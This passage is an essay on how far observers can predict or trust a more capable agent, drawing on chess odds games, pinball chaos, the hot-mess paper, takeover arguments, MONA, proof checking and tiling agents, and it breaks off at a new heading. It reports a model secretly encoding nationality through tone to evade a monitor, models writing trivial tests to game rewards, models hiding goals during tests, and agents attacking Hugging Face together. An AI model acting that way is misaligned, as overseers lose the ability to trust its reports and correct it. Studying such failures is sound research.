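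People are worse at predicting language models when they rely on their intuitions about other people. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2024 on about 19,000 cases in which somebody saw how a person or a model had answered one question, then guessed whether it would get another right. We expect a person who can solve a difficult equation to be able to add up a bill, but language models don't always follow this pattern. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted the capable models with questions those models got wrong.

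An earlier study led by Zhou found a related problem in several families of models. The larger versions answered more questions correctly, but much of the improvement was on hard questions, and they still failed on some that people considered easy. Even on the easiest questions, users could not be sure of a correct answer. Success on hard questions predicted success on easy ones much less reliably than a grandmaster's wins against other grandmasters predict wins against beginners.

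A model's forecasts of its own success have the same weakness. In 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked language models how likely they were to succeed at particular tasks, and all the models were overconfident. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

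## Where the chess comparison fails and results become uncertain too

Someone who predicts that a chess champion will beat an amateur knows that both players want to win, the rules stay the same, each side starts with the same pieces, nobody rolls dice, and thousands of earlier games provide ratings of the players' strength. Few contests outside chess meet all five conditions. Fixed rules are often the first condition to fail, since in a rich domain a player might win by bribing the referee or by unplugging an opponent that is a machine.

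### Starting without a rook or a queen

Strong chess players have long given weaker ones a head start by removing some of their own pieces, which is called playing at odds. Volunteers run versions of the engine Leela that do this against anyone on the website Lichess. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they passed a million games in December 2025.

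Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results of the most careful test, which took place in Jerusalem that November. Nineteen people, most of them strong club players or masters, played Leela at a chess club for prize money, under conditions that ruled out cheating. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. In most of the games Leela started without a rook. The table compares these games with blitz games at the same handicap.

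| Time limit at rook odds | Leela's opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |

The Elo formula predicts the first score for a player rated about 2320 with all the pieces, and the second for one rated about 2910. Giving the humans more time to think therefore lowered Leela's equivalent rating by nearly 600 points.

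In March 2026 the same team offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half over 30 games in a row at a larger handicap, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters and nine international masters tried at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, winning 20 to 14. The next best player lost 25 to 32.

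Experts had badly underestimated how much of a material disadvantage skill could offset. For decades, nearly everyone would have said that an extra rook was enough for a master to beat any machine in a slow game. Hikaru Nakamura, among the strongest blitz players in history, lost a 14-game match to Leela at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says that he was surprised to lose at all. These people knew the rules, the goal, and that Leela was far stronger than they were. They still got the result wrong because nobody had a record of such games to use in judging what a rook was worth.

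Even so, for every handicap there is a rating at which the weaker player has an even chance against the stronger one. Leela Chess Zero's estimate for slow games is about 2400 with a rook handicap and 2600 with a knight handicap. Near that rating, knowing that one side is vastly more skilled barely helps an observer predict who will win.

Leela overcomes a handicap by keeping the position complicated until the human makes a mistake, which requires predicting what sort of mistakes people make. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that Leela's odds versions trained against the Maia networks, which imitate human players. The commenter also says that, until recently, the odds versions played worse if they searched too far ahead, because they found the perfect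 replies to their own best tricks.

The method also needs enough pieces to make complications with. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life, took on Leela without its bishops and knights and won within nine games. Once he had traded off some of the remaining pieces, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. (The site's statistics probably flatter Leela, since people who start winning tend to stop playing or choose a smaller head start.)

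Past games help predict results only while the players stay the same. In February 2024, Leela's developers estimated in *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* that the rook-odds version would play rapid chess at a level between 2300 and 2500. By the end of 2025, it was beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games. Opponents can also learn from past games. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Blass describes playing his first seven moves against the queen-odds version from memory because he had seen its replies in earlier games. He stopped playing it partly because preparing was too easy.

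### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In chess, a move always does what the player intends, but many real plans depend on things that nobody can control or compute. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how severe this limit can be for a ball bouncing between three round bumpers.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance x apart, heading for a bumper of radius R. Because the bumper is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles, and they leave in directions that differ by at least 2x/R. The next bumper is at least a distance L away, so by the time they reach it, the gap between them has grown to at least 2L/R times what it was. After N bounces,

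gap ≥ (2L/R)ᴺ × x

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than a bumper's radius, so one ball could hit the middle of a bumper that the other misses. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone, however intelligent, from fixing the ball's starting position much more precisely than an atom's width without making its speed less certain.

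An observer who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely would let him predict only eight or nine more.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that they keep the ball away from the bumpers by catching it on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that brings it back. He also writes that without predictions you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The experts' play suggests that this is true only of someone who has to play among the bumpers. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that an advanced AI asked for a plan would come up with one that doesn't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

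An agent can also correct errors while they are small. Suppose a player could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its planned path after every bounce. The error would grow to only about half a millimetre before each nudge, so the ball could follow the path indefinitely. If he could nudge it only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach about 6 cm, and the ball would often have missed a bumper by then. An agent can stay on course if it can notice and correct errors before they grow too large, as a driver has plenty of time to do after a wrong turn.

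Even a small advantage makes the overall result nearly certain if the agent gets enough attempts and can survive the failures. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round will win a majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time.

Chance therefore matters most when the agent gets one attempt, can't correct it halfway, and can't choose a safer route to the same goal. A general who must land an army on a fixed date three weeks away can't find out what the weather will be. Detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). But a general who can wait for a good forecast mostly avoids the problem.

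Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, since even a superintelligence couldn't always predict their reactions. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances. Even if it does, this would protect people better against a single message written in advance than against someone who can watch their reactions and try again.

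### Being wrong about the goal

A visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport may be wrong about where they are going. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the friend has secretly arranged a farewell party across town. The visitor's chance of reaching the airport is then

P(airport) = 0.95 × P(airport, if that is the goal) + 0.05 × P(airport, if the party is the goal)

If the friend gets where he wants to go 80% of the time, and a driver heading for the party never ends up at the airport, the visitor has a 76% chance of reaching the airport. A perfect driver would raise that to 95%, which is the most that skill can achieve. If the friend is heading for the party, knowing the city better makes him more likely to cause the visitor to miss his flight.

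An observer's confidence in a result can therefore never be much higher than his confidence in the goal. If he has no idea what the agent wants, he can infer from its skill that it will probably succeed, but not what the world will look like afterwards. The boat that drove in circles was quite good at collecting points, but anyone who predicted that it would finish the race would have been wrong.

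Even in chess, an agent's goal can be less obvious than it seems. When Leela gives odds, it is set up to face an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it will often accept a draw by repetition if the opening has gone badly. In Jerusalem, the weaker players tended to take these draws, while the stronger ones played on. As a result, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against the titled players but only 2321 overall. Someone who thought Leela always played for a win would have been too confident that it would beat the weaker players.

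### The hot-mess hypothesis

All of this assumes the agent has a steady goal. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that very intelligent agents will have one. His "hot mess" hypothesis is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour fits the pursuit of any single goal. He observes that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. If he is right, both the agent's actions and the result would become harder to predict as its advantage grew.

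To test the idea, he asked acquaintances who researched neuroscience or machine learning to list AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations, 60 in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as pursuing one consistent set of goals. He told nobody the hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and AI models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

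Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and says the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also suggests the result may arise because people understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's, and mistake sensible actions they can't follow for incoherent ones. This is a serious problem for the survey, because by Vinge's principle a superior agent's actions should baffle people even when the agent knows exactly what it wants.

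An incoherent agent could still be very effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of effectiveness as total capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. By that measure, an agent with ten times the capability of another is still five times as effective if it wastes half of its capability and the other wastes none. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly objected that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one without being more coherent.

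### Measuring whether models fail consistently

A better test would look at results, where an observer's bafflement doesn't matter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, did this with language models. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one run to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if the mistakes are almost entirely erratic.

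The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where software either passes a test (1) or fails it (0). If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance divided by the error is therefore p. Over many tests, this ratio is roughly the chance that a model will pass a test on one run given that it failed the same test on another.

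The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and matters such as being disconnected, and they fixed bugs in real software. On all these tasks, the models made more erratic errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

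Longer reasoning might simply be a sign of a harder question. To check this, the researchers divided each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were more erratic.

The effect of capability was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic or more so, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved sooner at aiming for the right place than at reaching it reliably.

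Averaging several answers to the same question made the models more consistent. An average of 32 answers has about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer. But averaging doesn't help when an agent takes a single action, such as deleting a database, because the effects of that action can't be averaged with those of actions it might have taken instead.

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that hardly ever made a mistake would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were erratic, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. On the programming tasks, a model that passes a test in 27 runs out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes in 3 out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.1, yet their results are equally easy to predict. RobertM also thinks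 the findings about model size are mixed at best and provide almost no evidence about superintelligence.

One of the study's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

Another commenter asked whether the finding about task length was trivial, since everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But mistakes can become more common without becoming more erratic. If a model had the same chance of passing every programming test, for example, the measure would equal that chance, so a harder task that lowered the chance would also lower the measure, whereas the researchers found that it rose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection to the comparison of longer and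 shorter attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, so the extra variation may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The best defence of the study came from a commenter on RobertM's post, who argued that a model that had become very good at planning but had learned the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, because it would be pursuing that goal. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence that a model is not like this. RobertM replied that a model hiding its real goal would behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it. The commenter accepted that the evidence was extremely weak.

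The study's main lesson for an observer is that when these models failed at a long task, it was hard to predict how they would fail, and knowing what they were supposed to want didn't help much. But the researchers tested these models in the summer of 2025, and newer agents can keep pursuing an unintended aim, as hundreds did when they attacked Hugging Face together in 2026.

### Expecting to lose without knowing how

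The chess comparison has been most prominent in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. You can be sure that a far stronger chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will use. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity should expect the same in a conflict with a superintelligence. They tell a story in which an AI takes over, but they offer it as an illustration, not a forecast of the steps.

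This is a good answer to people who say that if nobody can explain how an AI would win, it won't. Suppose a much less capable observer would miss a winning plan 95% of the time if one existed. If there is no plan, he will always fail to find one. His failure multiplies the odds that there is a plan by 0.95, which hardly changes them. But for the same reason, being unable to see how we would lose is no evidence that we would.

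The argument also needs three premises that the chess comparison doesn't establish: somebody builds an AI with a large enough advantage, its goals conflict with ours, and its advantage outweighs everything that people start with, such as control of the power stations. Critics say that the comparison assumes the first and third. We know a chess player's advantage from a record of games, and no such record exists for an AI against humanity. If "superintelligent" just means "able to beat us", the conclusion that a superintelligent AI could beat us is true by definition.

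Some critics reject the premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing about a different controversy in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Others doubt that intelligence brings much power, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. Defenders of the book reply that the differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligent AI, and that persuasion is a skill an AI could improve. The critics answer that an AI can't practise on heads of state as it can practise chess, which seems a fair point about how quickly it could learn.

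*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends odds games to people who feel sure that a structural advantage will beat superior intelligence. The games should make those people less sure, given how wrong the experts were about rook odds. But Leela could lose thousands of games and start again. An AI that tried to escape human control and failed might not get another attempt, and its opponents could change the rules after seeing the first one.

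Critics' other main charge is that nobody can test the argument. Sohl-Dickstein had already complained in 2023 that many ideas about AI risk were supported only by long written arguments. He said people commonly imagine that one part of a system, such as its intelligence, becomes infinite while the rest stays the same, and then reason about what would follow. Critics say the book's conclusion is similarly impossible to refute, because if AI systems behave well, its defenders can say the systems are waiting until they are stronger.

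The reply is that people can test the claims the conclusion depends on, even though nobody can safely test the conclusion itself. This seems right, provided both sides say beforehand what they expect to see. The table lists some observations that could count as evidence.

| What to observe | Would support Yudkowsky and Soares | Would support their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Contests in which people have a head start, such as AI attackers against well-prepared defenders | Better AI keeps overcoming larger head starts, in many different domains | The head start that AI can overcome stops growing, or grows only in games it can practise endlessly |
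| Long projects in business or politics, where luck matters | AI agents reach their goals more and more reliably | Their reliability levels off while their other abilities keep improving |
| Many runs of the same long task | Failures lead towards the same unintended aim | Failures go in unrelated directions, even for the most capable models |
| Behaviour in situations unlike those in training | Models often pursue goals that their developers didn't expect | Developers predict the models' goals correctly |

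Good behaviour in the last two rows is weaker evidence if a model can tell a test from real use, because a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to behave well in the test. Sohl-Dickstein points out that this problem applies only to coherent agents. If AI systems are incoherent, they have no steady goal to hide, and their faults should be obvious at every stage of development.

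## Ways to rely on an agent whose actions cannot be foreseen

A patient who can't follow what a surgeon does can still have good reasons to go ahead with the operation. She might ask him to use only methods she understands, have another surgeon examine his plan, or trust his training and his motives. Researchers have proposed versions of all three for robots and AI systems.

### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

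Someone working beside a robot arm makes two kinds of inference about it. If she knows which cup it is going to pick up, she expects it to move in a certain way, and if she doesn't, she tries to tell which cup from how it moves. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* calls these goal-to-action and action-to-goal inference. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bases a definition on each. A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion.

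They assume, much as Baker and his colleagues did, that people expect efficient movement, so the most predictable path to a cup is the cheapest one. The most legible path is often different. Suppose two cups stand 9 units ahead of a robot's hand, one of them 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right. The observer thinks the robot is equally likely to want either, and the cost of a path is its length. Once the hand has reached some point, the odds that it is going for the right-hand cup are

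exp(distance to the left cup − distance to the right cup) : 1

The table compares three ways of reaching the right-hand cup. In each case the hand goes straight to the point in the second column and then straight to the cup.

| Path | Where the hand goes first | Chance the observer should then give the right-hand cup | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 ahead, 1 to the right | 71% | 9.5 |
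| Slightly exaggerated | 3 ahead, 3 to the right | 92% | 10.2 |
| Wildly exaggerated | 9 to the right | 98% | 19.8 |

Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the predictability of a robot's motion can conflict with its legibility, which is how clearly the motion shows the robot's goal. The direct path is more predictable, but a path 8% longer makes the goal much clearer.

The formula goes wrong in the last row because it assumes that the hand must be going for one of the two cups. A person who saw the hand veer off to the side would probably wonder whether it was going for either. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how far the robot could stray from the expected path. People recognised the robot's goal better when it stayed within the limit, but became much less sure what it intended when it went beyond.

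A robot reaching for a cup can move predictably without losing any capability, because people already know how to do that. But a chess champion who made only the moves an amateur expected would play like the amateur. Legibility is a weaker requirement, because an agent can make its goal clear without making its plan clear, and people mainly need to know the goal to predict the result. It still requires a cooperative agent, since a robot that can calculate which path best reveals its goal can also use that ability to mislead people about it.

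### Rewarding only the steps an overseer can see the point of

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep an agent's plans understandable by changing how it learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high ones. At each step, ordinary training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected total of all later rewards

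The second term lets such programs discover plans that nobody foresaw. It gives a strange early action credit for a good ending, even if no person can see how the action helped.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces that term:

reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, which he must give without seeing the outcome. The agent can still work towards distant results, but it learns to do so only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

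In one of the experiments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A second model acted as a monitor and penalised any rewrite that mentioned nationality. The researchers had invented the applications so that an applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision 100% of the time, while whether their cash flow was positive predicted it only 70% of the time.

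Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the nationality on secretly by writing in a favourable or unfavourable tone, then basing its decision on that tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left her very little disposable income. The monitor rarely flagged this. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by swapping nationalities and leaving everything else unchanged, which made the model's score fall sharply.

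Under MONA, the score settled at roughly the best level possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference. To see why, suppose a correct decision earns 1 point. A neutral rewrite leads to about 0.7 points on average and a slanted one to 1 point, and the monitor penalises neither. Ordinary training rewards the rewrite for the decision that follows, so it reinforces the slant. MONA rewards the rewrite based only on the monitor's assessment, which is the same for both rewrites.

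MONA therefore lost up to 30 percentage points of measured performance on this task, all of which came from using information that the researchers wanted the model to ignore. MONA didn't rely on better detection, since both versions had the same monitor. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still produced the hidden code. In another task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training it wrote tests that were correct but trivial to pass, whereas with MONA it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

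The drawback is greater when a plan that the overseer doesn't understand is a good one. AlphaGo's move 37 at first looked like a mistake to experts, so a human overseer would probably have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues think that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. The agent can still play better than the overseer. They prove that if he bases his approval of each step on how well he could expect to do from there, the agent will do at least as well as he would. In chess, it could consider every legal move and choose the one that would leave him in the best position, even if he would have overlooked it. But it wouldn't learn a move whose point he couldn't see even after it had been made.

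Giving the overseer better foresight can reduce this drawback, but it can also bring back the original problem. In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The agent quickly learned to slant its rewrites for the copy. They suggest that a prediction market might fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the slant would correctly predict a high score and so raise the approval. MONA's protection depends on the overseer not rewarding tricks whose usefulness he can't see.

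MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that memorises the answers to its tests, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The experiments with language models were only two steps long. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still notice and correct. That advice seems less sound after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated in a way that OpenAI hadn't expected.

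### Checking a proof that nobody predicted

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding those two numbers. Anyone could check the multiplication, even though nobody in his audience could have predicted the numbers.

Proof-checking programs such as Lean extend this to mathematical arguments that are far too long or difficult for most people to follow. The author writes the argument in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program checks each step. The result of the check does not depend on how clever or honest the author was.

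AI systems can now write such proofs themselves. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of its Astra model found new results on a number of mathematical problems. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean version of each. At the prices OpenAI charged for another of its models, finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000.

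Anyone who could have predicted one of these proofs line by line would already have solved the problem. To rely on a proof, however, a mathematician has to trust the checker and read the definitions and the final statement to make sure they mean what everybody thinks they mean, which is far less work than following the whole argument. If the formal statement describes a slightly different problem, the checker will accept a correct proof of that problem instead.

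This works only for claims that somebody can state exactly, such as "this proof is valid", and not for vaguer ones such as "this plan would be good for the country".

### When experts can't agree on what is good

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety research, a kind of plan that nobody can check mechanically. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal independently from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

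The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Guessing would give 50%.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, researcher strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

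The last figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons. Still, an outsider could apparently learn almost nothing from most of these judgements about what another expert would think, and discussion seems to have helped only when the researchers were confident afterwards.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons for researchers' disagreements about proposals. The largest group (23%) involved different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. Another 21% came from weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently, and in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings, but the different expectations may persist until somebody does the research.

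Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had been strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The AI models they tested agreed between about 41% and 60% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. With 92 pairs, coin flips would agree between about 40% and 60% of the time in 19 attempts out of 20. All the other models were within that range, and even the best was barely distinguishable from chance.

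The comparison with people is not entirely fair. In comments under *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. A co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. The figures also measure agreement rather than correctness, and experts who shared a mistaken belief would agree on the worse proposal.

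In the comments under *TASTE*, an author of the study also explained that tests of research judgement are easier to build where experiments produce a score than where people have to supply the answers. The author expected developers to use such score-based tests to make models much better at judging that kind of research, but was unsure how far the improvement would carry over to research that is hard to verify. If it carries over poorly, models' judgement may improve fastest where people can already check the results.

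### What a check is worth

A check is useful only to the extent that it treats good and bad plans differently. If a plan passes,

odds that it is good = odds beforehand × P(pass, if good) / P(pass, if bad)

If the preferred proposals in TASTE really were the better ones, and you had no idea which of two to choose, advice from a judge who is right 77% of the time would give you odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favor of the proposal they recommended. The best model's advice would give you odds of 1.5 to 1. A proof checker almost never passes an invalid proof, so its approval can make you nearly certain that a proof is valid, even if you extremely doubted it before.

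An imperfect check becomes weaker when the agent can try many plans in private. Suppose a reviewer approves one bad plan in 100. An agent that simulates the reviewer on 500 independent bad plans has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that the reviewer would approve. If the agent submits only that plan, the reviewer's approval is very weak evidence that the plan is good. The same search would not help the agent get a bad plan past a checker that never makes mistakes.

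Checking can fail completely when an agent is strongly uncontainable, meaning that its plans can rely on facts the observer doesn't know. A person in the 10th century would be as likely to approve a correct blueprint for an air conditioner as one with the essential parts connected wrongly, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and he learns nothing by inspecting either one.

He could reject every plan he doesn't understand, but then he would stay hot. MONA has the same drawback. He could build the machine and see whether the room gets cooler, but this test would miss effects he doesn't know to measure. Manufacturers had been putting CFCs in cooling equipment for about 40 years before chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

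The agent could also teach the observer the physics behind its plan, as Robin Hanson's reply to Vinge suggests. The observer would then be relying on the agent's lessons to judge the agent's plan. He can partly protect himself by testing each lesson separately, for instance by compressing air in a pump and feeling it get warm. This takes time and works only if the lessons have consequences he can observe.

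### Approving a successor in general terms

By Vinge's principle, an AI system that designs a more capable successor can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it can't approve the successor's actions one by one. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called the kind of reasoning such a system needs "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper on it, presents this reasoning as part of keeping a self-improving system aligned with human interests.

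The simplest version of the problem has an agent that acts only on proofs. Let G be the statement that the agent's goal comes true, such as "nobody gets hurt". Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. The agent may take an action b only if it has proved in T that

if I do b, then G

An observer who trusts T can rely on this agent without knowing what it will do, because the agent takes only actions it has proved safe.

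Suppose the agent now wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is much better at finding proofs. Before it can do so, it has to prove that building the successor leads to G. It might argue like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The argument involves no particular action. If it worked, the successor could use it to approve a successor of its own, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called such agents "tiling" agents, because each approves another very similar to itself, in a repeating pattern. The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their 2013 paper on these agents.

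### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The agent can't use the second step. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. More exactly, if T can prove "if T proves X, then X", then T can prove X.

For example, suppose nobody has inspected a bridge, and T accepts the principle "If T proves that the bridge will hold, then the bridge will hold."

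1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then the bridge will hold."
2. Suppose that T proves L. A computer can check any proof, and T can describe what the computer does, so T also proves that T proves L. Combining this with L itself, T proves that the bridge will hold.
3. By the principle about the bridge, the bridge will hold.
4. Steps 2 and 3 have shown that if T proves L, then the bridge will hold. This is exactly what L says, and the reasoning used only methods available in T. So T has proved L.
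5. T can verify that it has proved L. By L, the bridge will hold.

T has now proved that the bridge will hold, without using any facts about bridges. If T included the assumption that whatever it proves is true, the same steps would also prove that the bridge will collapse, and T would be useless because it proves both.

The agent can therefore accept "if T proves that action b leads to G, then it does" only for actions that it can itself prove safe. It would have to work out in advance which actions the successor might take and prove each one safe, which is what it was trying to avoid. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust successors the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises from requiring the agent to prove that each change to itself is safe, which some people propose as a solution.

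The agent can prove that a theory weaker than its own is trustworthy, so it could build a successor that uses the weaker theory. That successor could then build another that uses a still weaker one. If the agent starts with a series of 100 theories, each strong enough to prove the next one trustworthy, it runs out after 99 successors. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, which is a drawback for an agent trying to improve itself.

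Looser rules can make an agent too trusting. Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that must press a button at some point but may leave the job to its successor. If each agent can prove that the next one will make sure an agent presses the button, they can all put it off, and none of them ever presses it.

### Self-trust without proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and people rely on one another without proof all the time. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle the theorem poses doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). But he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

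In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues took a large step towards this with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove or disprove them, and revises those probabilities as it calculates. You can think of each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

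One consequence is that the algorithm comes to trust its own later opinions. If X is a mathematical claim, then roughly

P now (X, given that P later (X) is above p) ≥ p

For example, it might give a 10% chance that a certain distant digit of π is a 7. If you asked what the chance would be supposing that a later version of itself were more than 90% sure the digit is a 7, it would say at least about 90%, even without knowing what the later version will conclude. If it regularly gave a lower figure, a trader could make money by buying those bets from it.

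This gets around Löb's theorem because the trust is never complete. The rule holds only approximately and in the long run, with errors that shrink as the algorithm runs. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use. It also trusts only later mathematical opinions reached by the same method, so the result doesn't cover a successor that has a new design or acts in the world. Demski and colleagues extend the approach to actions, sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their own way of making decisions. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

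Trust based on design could offer more than either of the other approaches, since the observer wouldn't have to understand the plan or even see it. But it has the least evidence behind it. The results are theorems about idealised agents whose makers wrote down the goal exactly. Developers train the leading AI systems instead of writing down their goals, and those systems act without a prior proof.

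### Deferring to someone who knows more

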